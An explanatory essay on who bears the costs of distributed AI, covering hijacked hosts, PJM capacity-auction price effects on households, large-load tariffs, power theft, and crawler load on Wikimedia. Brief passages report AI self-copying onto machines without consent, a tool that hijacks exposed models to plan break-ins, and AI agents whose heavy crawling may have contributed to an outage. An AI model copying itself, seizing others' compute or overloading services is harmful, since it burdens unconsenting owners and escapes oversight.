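# Distributed AI on other people's infrastructure, and who is responsible for its costs

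## What distributed AI needs from others

Distributed AI is AI whose computation runs on many machines in different places, often with different owners. The computation may be training, which adjusts a model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) using large amounts of data, or inference, in which the finished model responds to requests. Both need electricity, network connections and hardware, much of which belongs to neither the developer (the company that builds the model) nor the operator (the company or person who runs it for some purpose).

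Writers use "distributed" in different ways. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) uses it only for training that one organisation coordinates across several sites, and uses "decentralised" for training on machines that a community contributes. A wider sense of "distributed" suits questions of cost better, because it also includes machines whose owners never agreed to contribute anything.

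### Company-run, pooled and unauthorised systems

Apple's current models, a family of five introduced in June 2026, are an example of a company-run system. Two run on customers' devices. The larger of these has 20 billion parameters, which are kept in the device's flash storage, and uses between 1 and 4 billion of them at a time. The other three run on servers, and the most capable uses NVIDIA chips in Google's data centres. Although Apple has its own chips and operating system, it relies on its customers' batteries for some requests and on Google's data centres for others.

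In a pooled system, many owners contribute machines to a common effort. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model of 72 billion parameters that participants trained over ordinary internet links. Anyone could join without approval. The organisers expected each participant to bring at least eight NVIDIA B200s, which are data-centre chips, and a blockchain-based scheme rewarded useful contributions, so the word "volunteers" fits them only loosely. Folding@home, which simulates proteins on donated computers, is closer to volunteering in the ordinary sense. Kryś and colleagues put its peak at about 280,000 graphics processors.

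An unauthorised system runs on machines without their owners' agreement. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes a tool that the security company Symantec caught with a decoy posing as an unprotected AI service. The tool looks for models that their owners have left open to the internet and uses them to plan break-ins. "Running a model always costs someone money," Symantec noted. In this case it is the owner, who loses processing time or pays fees to a commercial provider. Because the tool had reached a decoy, the case has no known victim and no measured loss. There are many real targets, however, including exposed servers running Ollama, a program for operating open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download). SecurityWeek quotes another security company, SentinelOne, which describes these servers as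 "widely distributed, unevenly managed, and only partially attributable".

People agree to varying degrees to have AI run on their machines. A browser update may install a model on the laptop of someone who agreed to updates in general. AI that copies itself onto other people's machines, which has so far happened mostly in experiments, does so without the owners' agreement.

### Who supplies what, and what happens if they stop

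Companies spread training across several sites partly because few sites can supply enough electricity for the largest runs. Kryś and colleagues, writing in mid-2025, put the demand of these runs at well above 100 megawatts, roughly the consumption of 80,000 households, and cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Utilities supply the data centres with power. When a model runs on a phone or a home computer, the household pays for the electricity through its own bill.

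Cutting the power stops a machine at once, but the rest of the system may keep running. A company that trains at four sites can lose one and carry on more slowly, if it has kept recent copies of the model. Pooled training is designed to continue when participants leave. When the Covenant-72B run had fewer participants than it needed, the organisers held one training setting steady for another 13,500 steps so that the run could still get through its planned data, though it took longer.

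Internet providers and the owners of long-distance fibre supply network capacity, and how much a system needs depends on its design. Conventional training combines the results from all chips at every step, which requires very fast links. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for a while before the sites combine their changes. Kryś and colleagues report that this often reduces communication by a factor of up to 500. In the Covenant-72B run, each participant took 30 steps between exchanges and compressed its update more than 146-fold. Such a run can work over slow connections, but this one also depended on storage at Cloudflare, a network services company, where every participant uploaded updates for the others to download. If Cloudflare had closed those accounts, training would probably have stopped until the participants agreed on another store.

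Chips come from fewer suppliers than anything else on the list. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) repeats the usual case for regulating AI through its hardware, which is that large clusters are hard to hide, sellers can refuse buyers, inspectors can count chips, and a few firms control chip production. Refusing to sell works slowly, because the buyer can keep running the chips it already has and loses only additions and replacements. The BlockTrain proposal would weaken this control further by dividing training into pieces small enough for consumer hardware. Kryś and colleagues doubt that such methods make chips unimportant. Low-communication training changes how developers can arrange their chips without reducing the number they need, so export controls should still be effective.

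Whoever owns the machine that holds the chips is a host, whether or not they agreed to be one. A cloud company can suspend an account, and a phone's owner can delete a model if they know it is there and the settings allow it. How much this achieves depends on whether the operator can go elsewhere. *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (Hu and Rong, 2026) points out that once authorities apply pressure, the operator of an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) can move it from a commercial cloud to a desktop computer or to an open market for computing power.

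Distributed AI needs permission from states. TechNode's *Apple delays AI-powered Siri in EU and China over regulatory hurdles* (2026) reports that Apple held back its redesigned Siri assistant from mainland China and the European Union in June 2026, citing regulatory requirements. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms, for the delay on iPhones and iPads in the EU, according to Telecompaper's *Apple unveils Siri AI as EU, China rollouts face delay*. The regulators might well give a different account. *Apple Intelligence reportedly coming to China in December, but without Siri AI* (2026) gathers press reports that, by October, Chinese regulators had approved Alibaba's models for Apple's AI features and Apple planned a limited launch in December.

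Refusal works on Apple because Apple sells phones openly and wants to keep doing so. It works less well on people who can move their equipment. Hu and Rong give the example of Bitcoin mining, which moved to more permissive countries after China banned it in 2021.

### Supplying a service and bearing its side effects

An external cost is one that an activity imposes on someone who did not choose it and is not compensated for it. Suppose a utility builds a power line for a data centre and recovers part of the expense from all its customers. A household that pays a little more each month as a result bears an external cost. It is a third party, meaning that it is not the AI system's developer, operator or customer. The utility is in a different position because it signed a contract and had some say in the price.

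In *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, Coleman (2005) puts this difference in legal terms. Contract law lets people create duties for themselves, while tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence, imposes duties on them. When Cloudflare agrees to store files, it takes on a duty to its customer. Tort law determines whether it also owes a duty to a stranger harmed by the resulting model, and Cloudflare's terms of service cannot take away the stranger's claim.

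A supplier can also agree to accept the side effects of its service. A cloud company that expects complaints about some accounts may charge extra for dealing with them. But it can only charge for problems it foresees, and the extra money goes to the company, not to anyone the account harms. The owner of a hijacked server hasn't agreed to provide the service or accept its side effects.

Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, argued that causing an external cost does not by itself settle who should pay for it. The standard example was a factory whose smoke harms its neighbours, and economists had mostly concluded that the state should make the owner liable, tax the smoke or move the factory. Coase objected that the harm is reciprocal, because sparing the neighbours harms the factory. The Fraser Institute's *Resolving Disputes* (2023) quotes the article as saying that the task "is to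 avoid the more serious harm".

In Coase's example, cattle stray onto a farmer's land and destroy crops worth $1 a ton. Two steers destroy 3 tons a year and three destroy 6 tons, so the third steer does $3 of damage. If the law makes the rancher liable, the rancher pays that $3 and keeps the third steer only if it brings in more. If the law does not, the farmer will offer up to $3 to have the steer removed, and the rancher gives up that money by keeping the steer. The third steer costs the rancher $3 under either rule, so the herd ends up the same size and the rule affects only how the money is divided between the rancher and the farmer.

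All this assumes that bargaining is free, which Coase called "a very unrealistic assumption". People have to find one another, negotiate, write a contract and check that the other side keeps it. When that costs more than the bargain would gain, the parties keep the rights and duties the law first gave them, even if the result is wasteful. A utility and a data-centre company can negotiate for months with lawyers on both sides. But half a million households cannot each negotiate with the data centre, and the owner of a hijacked server does not know whom to approach, so the initial legal rule matters a great deal to them.

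### Four grounds for responsibility

The four usual reasons for making a party pay are that it caused the harm, it could have prevented the harm most cheaply, it benefits from the activity, or it is able to pay. One reason can cover costs that another leaves unassigned. In *Distributing States’ Duties*, Collins (2016) asks how to divide the costs of what states owe, and proposes that where wrongdoing does not account for all of those costs, other sources of duty such as benefit, association or capacity might "top up" the shortfall.

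The argument from cheap prevention goes back to Guido Calabresi's book *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He took the main function of accident law to be reducing the sum of the costs of accidents and the costs of avoiding them. Posner (2005), in *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents*, credits the book with an influential simplification of that goal, which is to find the "cheapest cost avoider", also called the least-cost avoider, and make that party legally responsible.

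In a hypothetical case, an operator rents cloud machines and runs an AI agent on them for a client. Over a year, the agent has a one-in-ten chance of breaking into an outside company's database and doing $1 million of damage, so the expected loss is $100,000. The cloud company could prevent the break-in for $5,000 by restricting the connections the operator's account can open. The operator could prevent it for $20,000 by paying someone to approve the agent's riskier actions. The client makes most of the profit from the work. The model's developer is a large firm with far more money than anyone else involved.

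If responsibility follows causation, it falls on the operator, who set the agent going, though a lawyer could argue that the developer and the cloud company contributed. If it follows benefit, it falls on the client, and if it follows ability to pay, on the developer. The least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent the loss for the least money, is the cloud company, which can avoid an expected loss of $100,000 by spending $5,000. The same protection costs $20,000 if the operator acts instead, and $25,000 if both act. The usual negligence test, which compares the cost of a precaution with the expected loss, does not determine which of the two should act, because either precaution is well worth taking when the other party does nothing.

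Coase's reasoning reduces the conflict. If the law holds the operator liable, the operator can offer the cloud company anything between $5,000 and $20,000 to restrict the account. The two already have a contract, so they can negotiate this easily, and the cloud company takes the cheaper precaution even though liability falls on the party that caused the harm.

Liability fails if the operator is poor. An operator with $10,000 in assets can lose no more than that, so a one-in-ten chance of losing everything is an expected loss of only $1,000, and the operator will not spend $5,000 to prevent it. Ability to pay therefore affects whether the operator takes precautions, as well as whether the victim recovers anything. An operator whom nobody can identify has even less reason to be careful.

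One might also think it unfair to charge the cloud company $1 million for omitting a $5,000 precaution against someone else's agent. Coleman's criticism of Calabresi develops this worry. Tort law used to be about whether one person should compensate another for a particular harm. Calabresi asked what society should do about accidents in general, and he treated their costs as what matters about them, though he could equally have chosen wrongs or violated rights. Posner instead criticizes Calabresi for condemning liability for negligence as "absurd" without studying how it worked in practice, and cites later research which found that it does reduce accidents. Coleman's objection seems harder to answer when the supplier did nothing wrong, but Posner's also applies here, because somebody would have to measure numbers like those above.

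The $5,000 figure, for instance, counts only the cloud company's own spending. If the company cannot tell the agent's traffic from that of its other customers, it has to restrict them all. If fifty of those customers lose $500 each, the precaution costs $30,000 in total, and the operator becomes the least-cost avoider.

### What a supplier can see and stop

It therefore matters what each supplier can see of the AI system, and what it can stop without harming others. Hu and Rong make a similar point about regulation. They argue that rules depend on an identifiable party, detectable compliance, an authority with jurisdiction, and a party able to change the system's behaviour when told to. A supplier that sees nothing of the system can't detect whether it complies, and one that can stop nothing can't change its behaviour. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues,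 2026), a study for Australia's industry department, also identifies who is in a position to act on each risk. It finds that the available controls move out of an organisation's reach as its agents come to depend on shared platforms and public infrastructure.

A utility can measure a data centre's load, but it can't tell from a meter reading whether the computers are training a model or rendering a film, and cutting the power would stop every other customer's work in the building. A network operator can see the addresses and volume of traffic. Kryś and colleagues think such data might reveal that someone has split one large training run among several cloud companies to stay under a regulatory threshold, though detecting this would be difficult unless those companies shared information.

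Cloud companies can do better on both counts, since they know the account, the payment details and the number of chips in use, and can suspend one customer without affecting the others. Privacy technology limits what they can see. Apple says that its server system never stores user data or shares it with anyone, including Apple, and that the same guarantees hold on the NVIDIA chips in Google's data centres. If so, Google could presumably stop hosting the whole service, but would have little basis for refusing a single harmful request.

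By contrast, disconnecting a hijacked server harms few people besides its owner, but the owner may not know there is anything on it to stop.

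## How AI's electricity costs reach other customers

A data centre can pay its own electricity bill in full and still raise its neighbours' bills. Its demand can push up the price every customer pays for power, and other customers may also bear part of the cost of the lines built for it. The clearest figures on the price effect come from PJM Interconnection, which operates the largest grid in the United States. PJM serves 67 million people in the District of Columbia and all or parts of 13 states, according to Power Magazine.

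### How a capacity auction sets the price

PJM runs one market for electricity and another for capacity, which is a promise to be available when demand is highest. Some plants run so rarely that electricity sales alone would not cover their costs. Capacity payments give their owners a reason to keep them open and investors a reason to build more. PJM normally holds its main capacity auction, the base auction, three years before the year it covers, but recent ones have been held less than three years ahead.

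*An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), written for New Jersey's utility regulator, describes the process. PJM first forecasts peak demand from past use, weather and economic trends. Past use is a poor guide to demand from data centres that do not exist yet, so utilities report the large new loads they expect and PJM adds them to the forecast. PJM then adds a reserve, currently 20% of the peak, so that it expects to run short on only one day in ten years. It calculates this reserve by simulating 40,300 years of weather, demand and breakdowns.

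Owners of power plants then offer capacity at a price. They can offer only the amount that PJM expects a plant to contribute in critical hours, so a 100 MW battery that lasts eight hours counted as 70 MW in the auction for 2027/28. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first until supply meets its demand curve, which sets how much it will pay for each level of reserve. On the current curve, it pays the maximum price when supply is at 99% of the requirement, half the maximum at 101.5% and nothing at 106%. PJM pays every accepted seller the same price, including those that asked for less. It bills the companies that supply retail customers, and those companies recover the money from their customers.

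An example shows why the single price matters. Suppose a small grid needs 100 MW of capacity. Some plants offer 60 MW at $50 per megawatt per day, others offer 40 MW at $100, and one last plant offers 10 MW at $300. Then a new data centre needs another 5 MW.

| | Before the data centre | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity needed | 100 MW | 105 MW |
| Price per megawatt per day | $100 | $300 |
| Existing customers pay per day | $10,000 | $30,000 |
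| Data centre pays per day | nothing | $1,500 |

The data centre pays the same rate as everyone else, and its $1,500 covers what the last plant charges for 5 MW. Existing customers pay $20,000 a day more for the 100 MW they were already using. All of that extra money goes to plants whose owners would have accepted $100 or less.

Economists call this a pecuniary externality, a side effect that works through prices. They usually worry about it less than about smoke or noise, because sellers gain what buyers lose and high prices attract new power plants, which bring prices back down. That reasoning is weak in PJM at the moment, because few new plants are coming online.

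The capacity price was $28.92 per megawatt per day in the auction for 2024/25 and $269.92 in the next one. Since then, a cap that grew out of an agreement between PJM and Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, has held it at about $330. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) gives the results of the latest auction, in July 2026. Sellers offered 139,595 MW, and PJM accepted 138,318 MW at the maximum price of $325, for a total of $16.4 billion. Only 525 MW came from new or upgraded plants. Even counting the capacity that some utilities arrange for themselves, PJM was 6,831 MW short of its requirement. It can probably still meet demand, but with smaller reserves and a higher risk of outages.

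### What the market monitor measures

Monitoring Analytics, an independent company led by Joseph Bowring, watches PJM's markets for abuse and reports on how they perform. To isolate the effect of data centres, it compares each auction's actual result with what the result would have been if the forecast had excluded their demand.

Lahvis and colleagues report that the monitor found large new loads raised suppliers' revenue, which customers pay, by 82.1% in the 2026/27 auction, but raised the amount of capacity PJM bought by only 0.7%. Without the price cap, revenue would have risen by 278% and capacity by 5.1%.

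Bowring told the trade publication Utility Dive that data centres accounted for $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion cost of the July 2026 auction, or 38%. Over the last four base auctions, they accounted for $29.4 billion of $63.6 billion, or 46%. Most of this comes from data centres that were unbuilt when PJM held the auctions. Utility Dive reported that unbuilt centres accounted for $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion that the monitor attributed to data centres in the 2027/28 auction. Over the first three of the four auctions, they accounted for $21.3 billion of $23.1 billion.

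These totals include what the data centres themselves pay. On the small grid, the monitor's method would give a total of $21,500 a day, of which the new data centre pays $1,500. If the data centre never opens, PJM has still bought 105 MW at $300, and existing customers owe the full $31,500. PJM holds smaller auctions later to correct for changed forecasts, but it may not recover what it paid.

The monitor's figure is better evidence of how much data centres raise prices than of how much they owe. On the small grid, the price would also fall back to $100 if households gave up 5 MW of air conditioning, so by the same test the air conditioners are responsible for the $20,000 too. The case for singling out data centres is that they account for most of the new demand. PJM attributes to them about 30 of the 32 gigawatts of growth in peak demand that it expects between 2024 and 2030. That seems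 a good reason to look to data centres for a remedy, but the argument depends on who came last, and Coase's point that harm is reciprocal applies to it.

### What a household pays

Data centres added $10.48 to the wholesale cost of each megawatt-hour through the capacity market in the first seven months of 2026, according to market monitor figures reported by Utility Dive (2026). A household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month, close to the US average, would therefore pay about $9.40 more a month, or $113 a year.

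This assumes that the supplier passes on the whole capacity charge without a markup and spreads it evenly over every kilowatt-hour. On that basis, a household in a small flat using 500 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $5.20, and one in an electrically heated house using 1,500 about $15.70. In practice, a home that uses a lot of power on hot afternoons may cost its supplier more, and a customer on a fixed-price contract may not pay until the contract ends.

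A rough calculation starting from the July auction's $6.3 billion gives a similar answer. That total comes to $94 a year for each of PJM's 67 million people, or $235 for a household of two and a half. People pay much of this indirectly, through shops, employers and public services. If homes use two-fifths of the electricity, the household's own bill includes $94 of it a year, or about $8 a month.

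Both figures leave out data centres' effect on the price of electricity itself and on transmission. The monitor says that customers pay more for these too, and they make up most of the bill. Utility Dive (2026) reported that capacity was only about 16% of PJM's wholesale costs in 2025. But data centres' capacity costs cannot explain most of the recent rise in prices. The total wholesale cost rose by about $37 per megawatt-hour, from $79.57 in the first seven months of 2025 to $116.53 in the same months of 2026. Even if the whole $10.48 were new, it would account for less than a third of that increase.

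### Slow supply and the auction's own rules

Supply is partly to blame. Coal plants offered 3,541 MW less in the July 2026 auction than in the one before, mainly because their owners plan to close them. Lahvis and colleagues cite a study which found that new gas projects took an average of 7.4 years to get from application to a connection agreement, while a data centre can open in two or three. The cost of a gas plant has also risen, from an estimated $1,100 per kilowatt in 2022 to as much as $3,000 now, because three manufacturers make most of the large turbines and have long backlogs. PJM blamed the shortfall in the 2027/28 auction on supply-chain problems as well as the surge in data-centre demand.

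PJM's rules also affect what customers pay. PJM pays some plants to stay open for reliability after their owners have asked to close them, and it used to leave these plants out of the auction if their owners did not offer them. A group of state regulators estimated that leaving out just two such plants would add about $14.5 billion to the cost of the next auction, Utility Dive reported. The entire previous auction had cost $14.7 billion. PJM now enters certain of these plants at a price of zero and credits the revenue to customers.

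Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) rebuilt the model that PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy. In *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, they estimate that errors in the model cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. They had earlier named PJM's auction design and modelling as the main reason for rising bills in the region.

Everyone in this argument has some stake in it. Boswall and colleagues write for SemiAnalysis, a research company that sells its energy model to clients. Companies that use PJM's markets pay for the monitor's work through PJM's charges, and the monitor is promoting its own reform. New Jersey's legislature ordered the Lahvis investigation, and the state's utility regulator produced it with public money while voters were complaining about their bills. PJM pays for its own reports and is defending its rules.

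The monitor and its critics can both be right, because they change different things in their calculations. The monitor holds supply and the rules fixed and removes the data centres. Boswall and colleagues correct the model. If someone had built another 10 MW on the small grid and offered it at $110, the data centre would have raised the price by $10 instead of $200. The same $20,000 a day can therefore result from both the data centre's demand and the missing plant. It would be a mistake to add the $29.4 billion and the $12 billion, or to subtract one from the other.

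### Large-load tariffs

A large-load tariff sets special terms for very large customers so that they pay the costs they cause. State regulators approve these tariffs because states control retail rates, while the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) controls wholesale markets and interstate transmission.

In July 2025, Ohio's regulator approved a tariff for new data centres above 25 MW served by AEP Ohio, a utility in PJM's territory. These data centres must pay for at least 85% of the capacity they sign up for, even if they use less, for up to 12 years, including a ramp-up period. They must also show that they are financially sound and pay an exit fee if they cancel.

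Suppose a utility spends $100 million on a line and a substation for a company's data centre and plans to recover the money evenly over 20 years, but the centre closes after five. Leaving interest aside, $75 million is still unpaid, and if 500,000 households have to cover it, each owes $150. A contract that made the company pay for 12 years in total would reduce this to $80. An exit fee equal to the whole unpaid amount would reduce it to nothing, if the company could still pay the fee. Utilities ask for deposits because they can keep them if the customer goes bankrupt.

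These terms work well for equipment that serves one customer, but they do much less to protect other customers from a higher capacity price. A data centre on the small grid could sign a 12-year contract, pay a deposit and never miss a payment, and existing customers would still pay $30,000 a day instead of $10,000.

A tariff can help indirectly by discouraging requests from developers who may never build. After Ohio introduced its terms, data-centre projects seeking connection to AEP Ohio fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Fewer speculative requests should lower the forecast and therefore the price. PJM has tightened its rules with the same aim. It now counts a new large load as firm only if the customer has made a financial commitment and also has a service obligation, a construction commitment or a long-term supply contract.

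PJM needs better forecasts. Lahvis and colleagues compare the large loads that utilities predicted for summer 2025 with those that appeared. Demand was 14% above the forecast in the zone around Chicago and 12% above it in Dominion's zone, which is mostly in Virginia. In three other zones, none of the predicted loads appeared.

### The White House pledge and a separate auction

On March 4, 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other data-centre companies pledged at the White House to protect consumers from price rises caused by their need for energy and infrastructure. Bowring says they cannot keep this promise under PJM's current rules. In the small-grid example, the data centre could pay for its own 5 MW and every wire that leads to it, but other customers would still be worse off unless it paid another $20,000 a day, and PJM's auction has no mechanism for that payment. A company can reduce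 the problem by bringing new generation of its own, but only if the plant is ready when the data centre opens.

Bowring instead proposes taking data centres out of the ordinary auction. They would first try to contract for their own generation, and PJM would hold separate auctions, with 15-year contracts, for those that could not. On the small grid, the data centre would pay $1,500 for its share of the $300 plant, and everyone else would keep paying $100. Owners of the cheaper plants would also prefer to sell at $300, so PJM would have to keep them in the ordinary auction, where it already requires nearly all existing plants to offer.

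PJM's board objects that removing data-centre demand from the auction could reduce the capacity it secures and weaken reliability. This objection is serious if the data centres connect anyway, because households would gain little from a cheaper auction if they had to share reserves with large customers for whom PJM had bought no capacity. The separate auction therefore needs a rule that data centres wait until their capacity exists or lose power first in a shortage. PJM and its members are discussing less reliable service for certain customers. AI training could tolerate this better than most uses of electricity because a developer can pause a run.

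### What FERC has done

On June 18, 2026, FERC issued orders about large loads to six grid operators. The order to PJM was a "show cause" order, which requires an operator to justify its existing rules or propose changes. Consumer advocates from five states complained that the order did not settle who pays for network upgrades, according to *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (Howland, 2026).

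PJM asked FERC to approve a one-off "backstop" purchase to fill its capacity shortfall. PJM said the plan's success depended on states protecting their retail customers from cost shifts (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). Even if FERC approves a fair division of costs among utilities, a state may still let a utility spread its share over every household. Maryland's consumer advocate warned that the purchase could expose customers to as much as $562 million in long-term costs (Azhar, 2026, *Maryland Consumer Advocate Challenges PJM Plan to Buy Power*).

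FERC approved only part of the plan in September because of concerns about how PJM would allocate the costs. PJM had planned to start taking offers on September 30 but postponed the purchase, Howland (2026) reports in *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*. By early November, utilities had cut their forecasts of large loads, and analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought the purchase might shrink from 6,800 MW to as little as 630 MW, Howland (2026) reports in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*. If PJM had gone ahead in September, it might have committed customers to ten times as much capacity as the new forecasts called for.

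The next base auction is due to open on December 9, 2026. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026) reports that the market monitor and state advocates asked PJM in November to delay it until PJM had removed data centres from the forecast. PJM's board refused. On November 27, advocates from Maryland, Delaware, Illinois, Pennsylvania and Ohio took the request to FERC and asked for a separate auction for data centres. *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction* (Focal News, 2026) reports that the advocates fear FERC will be unable to order refunds once the auction has run, and that PJM calls the proposal a "sweeping change" that FERC cannot properly consider in under two weeks. PJM also says that uncertainty about data centres is like the other uncertainties in its forecasts, a claim that is hard to accept after the revision of the backstop.

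FERC had not granted the delay by early December. It has approved a price limit for the auction of $337.83 per megawatt per day (Liu, 2026, *PJM capacity auction opens December 9*). Price limits save customers a lot of money in the short run. PJM estimates that without one, the July auction would have cost $29.7 billion instead of $16.4 billion, though sellers might have made different offers. But PJM warns that a price limit can discourage investment, and a lack of new plants is a large part of the problem.

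### The duty to serve

A utility generally can't turn data centres away. In return for a local monopoly, it has a duty to serve everyone in its territory who meets the approved terms and pays the approved rate, without unfair discrimination. It can make a large customer wait for new equipment or pay for it, but it can't refuse service because it considers AI a poor use of electricity.

A utility's duty to a large customer leaves open how quickly the utility must connect it. The Pennsylvania Office of Consumer Advocate (2026) argues that PJM can and must control the connection of large loads to the transmission system, and that its failure to do so makes existing customers pay unreasonable prices for less reliable service. On this view, a utility can honour its duty to a data centre and still make it wait until there is enough capacity for both it and existing customers.

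A utility's meters do not show what its customers compute. An engineer might guess that a site is training a large model if its power demand swings as thousands of chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results. But batteries can smooth those swings, and many data centres mix several kinds of work. Electricity rates therefore depend on things the utility can measure, such as how much power a customer draws, at what voltage and when.

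### AI on many small sites

Rules that apply only to large sites don't cover AI that runs on many small ones. PJM's threshold for a firm large load is 50 MW, and AEP Ohio's tariff starts above 25 MW. A company that puts 100 MW of chips on one campus exceeds both. If it rents space for the same chips in 40 buildings, each site uses 2.5 MW and falls below both thresholds, although the chips need just as much capacity at the peak.

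Pooled systems are even further below these limits. A server with eight B200 chips, the minimum for joining the Covenant-72B run, draws about 14 kilowatts at full load. It would take around 3,500 such servers to reach 50 MW. Phones and laptops that run AI at home use too little power for any such rule to apply to them.

A 14-kilowatt server can often use existing wires, so its owner may not cause the expense that minimum charges and exit fees are meant to recover. But on the small grid, another 5 MW raises the capacity price to $300 whether it comes from one building or from hundreds of homes. The utility doesn't report the small sites to PJM as large loads, so they enter the forecast only later, as part of a general rise in past use. Lowering the large-load threshold would cover some mid-sized sites, but no sensible threshold would cover a server in a garage. For small customers, it is probably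 better to charge everyone more for power at peak times, which doesn't require knowing what they are running.

### Stolen power and hidden computing

All of these remedies depend on the power being metered. Losses from illegal cryptocurrency mining give an idea of how much unmetered use can cost a utility. Malaysia's energy ministry told parliament in November 2025 that the national utility, Tenaga Nasional, had lost about 4.6 billion ringgit ($1.1 billion) to illegal miners since 2020. The loss averaged about $80,000 for each of the 13,827 sites found.

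Electricity thieves usually connect their machines to the supply ahead of the meter, or tamper with the meter so that it records too little. The utility still has to generate or buy the electricity, and it either absorbs the loss or recovers it from paying customers. The unplanned load can also overheat local equipment. To find the thieves, a utility can compare the power entering a neighbourhood through a transformer with the total on the customers' meters. Some power is always lost as heat in the wires, but a gap much larger than that suggests theft, and inspectors can then narrow the search to particular buildings.

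This method detects stolen electricity, but it would miss someone who secretly runs AI in a warehouse and pays the bill, because there would be no gap between the two readings.

A thief who has to buy the machines also has less reason to steal electricity for AI than for Bitcoin mining. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a server with eight B200s uses about $12,000 of electricity a year. If the server costs $400,000, the thief saves 3% of its price each year and risks losing the server in a raid. A used Bitcoin miner might cost $1,000 and use $2,600 of electricity a year, so free power can determine whether it is profitable. As old AI chips get cheaper, the incentive to steal power for them would become closer to the incentive for mining.

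## What AI traffic costs network operators and websites

Most home internet plans cost the same however much data the customer sends or receives. If a customer's traffic is unusually heavy, the extra cost may fall on the internet provider, its other customers or the website exchanging data with the customer.

### Who pays for internet traffic

A household pays an access provider, such as Comcast or Deutsche Telekom, for its connection. To reach the rest of the internet, the provider can buy transit, which means paying a larger network operator to carry its traffic to any destination. It can also peer with another operator, which means the two exchange traffic between their own customers, usually without payment. A website pays for its servers and bandwidth. Cloud companies typically charge it for data that leaves their servers but not for data that comes in.

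Transit sellers usually measure a customer's traffic every five minutes, discard the highest 5% of the month's readings and bill for the highest that remains. In a 30-day month, that leaves out the busiest 36 hours. Suppose a provider pays $200 a month for each gigabit per second and is billed for 40, or $8,000. If devices on its network start relaying another 5 gigabits per second around the clock, the bill rises by $1,000. An attack that sends out 1,500 gigabits per second for nine minutes adds nothing to the bill, although it may break the provider's equipment.

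### Why a crawler can cost more per page than a reader

A crawler is a program that fetches pages in bulk, often to collect training data for AI. The best-known figures on what crawlers cost come from the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia. According to *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025), the foundation caches recently requested pages, which means it keeps copies of them in regional data centres. If a thousand people nearby read the same article, only the first request goes to a core data centre. When a crawler fetches a thousand obscure articles, nearly all its requests go to a core data centre, where they cost much more to serve.

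Bots accounted for about 35% of Wikimedia's page views but at least 65% of its most expensive traffic. If both percentages describe the same set of requests, the average bot page view produced about 3.4 times as much expensive traffic as the average human one.

The bandwidth Wikimedia used for images, video and other media grew by 50% from January 2024 to early 2025, and Mueller and colleagues attribute most of the growth to programs collecting images for AI models. When Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, so many people watched a video of a 1980 presidential debate that network traffic doubled and some of Wikimedia's connections were full for about an hour. Human viewers caused that surge, but crawlers had already used up some of the spare capacity.

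The load has not eased since. In March 2026, *New global API rate limits* (Tweed, 2026) called the load "unsustainable" and announced limits on automated requests to all of Wikimedia's APIs. A month later, the Wikimedia Foundation's draft annual plan (2026) described "unprecedented increases in bot traffic" and falling page views.

In October 2026, Wikimedia said that AI agents operated by OpenAI had crawled millions of its pages and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service, a public tool for searching its database of facts. According to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026), the foundation thinks this traffic may have contributed to an outage in May, when half of outside queries timed out and six servers supplied data more than 20 hours old. The link is uncertain because a public query service has many heavy users, but Wikimedia's staff still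 had to spend donor-funded time finding out who was responsible.

Some open-source software projects traced as much as 97% of their traffic to AI companies' bots, according to a survey cited by KrebsOnSecurity (2025), the news site of the journalist Brian Krebs. *AI Bots Keep Overloading Servers. Should Website Owners Keep Paying?* (Montti, 2026) reports a 300% surge in automated traffic that brings sites no new revenue. These percentages are hard to convert into money. If a site pays 9 cents per gigabyte, a crawler that downloads 10 terabytes in a month costs it $900 in bandwidth alone. That could be the whole budget of a volunteer project, though it is trivial for a large publisher.

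### Blocking, charging and selling access

The mildest response is a robots.txt file, which lists the pages a site wants crawlers to avoid. Crawlers can ignore it. A site can also limit how fast each visitor downloads, which works well against a crawler that uses a few addresses and identifies itself honestly.

Some bots send their requests through residential proxies, services that route traffic through other people's home connections, sometimes on hijacked devices. Wikimedia's developers warn on MediaWiki that measures against such traffic can also hit legitimate users. Disguised traffic is also hard to measure. The heise online article *Wikipedia* reports that the foundation first counted a large rise in visits in May and June 2025 as human, then improved its detection and found that much of it came from bots.

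EFF, a digital rights group, suggests that sites turn pages into static files, which servers can send without querying a database. Each visit then takes less work for the server, and the site doesn't have to tell bots from people. This doesn't work for a service like Wikidata's, where each query is different. EFF is warier of CAPTCHAs and of "proof of work", in which the visitor's computer must solve a small puzzle before the page loads, because they can harm privacy and make sites harder to use.

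Proof of work may also deter human readers more than crawlers. If each puzzle takes one second, a crawler needs about 278 hours of computing to fetch a million pages. At 5 cents an hour, that costs its operator about $14, a negligible amount for an AI company. A reader with an old phone may wait much longer than a second for every page.

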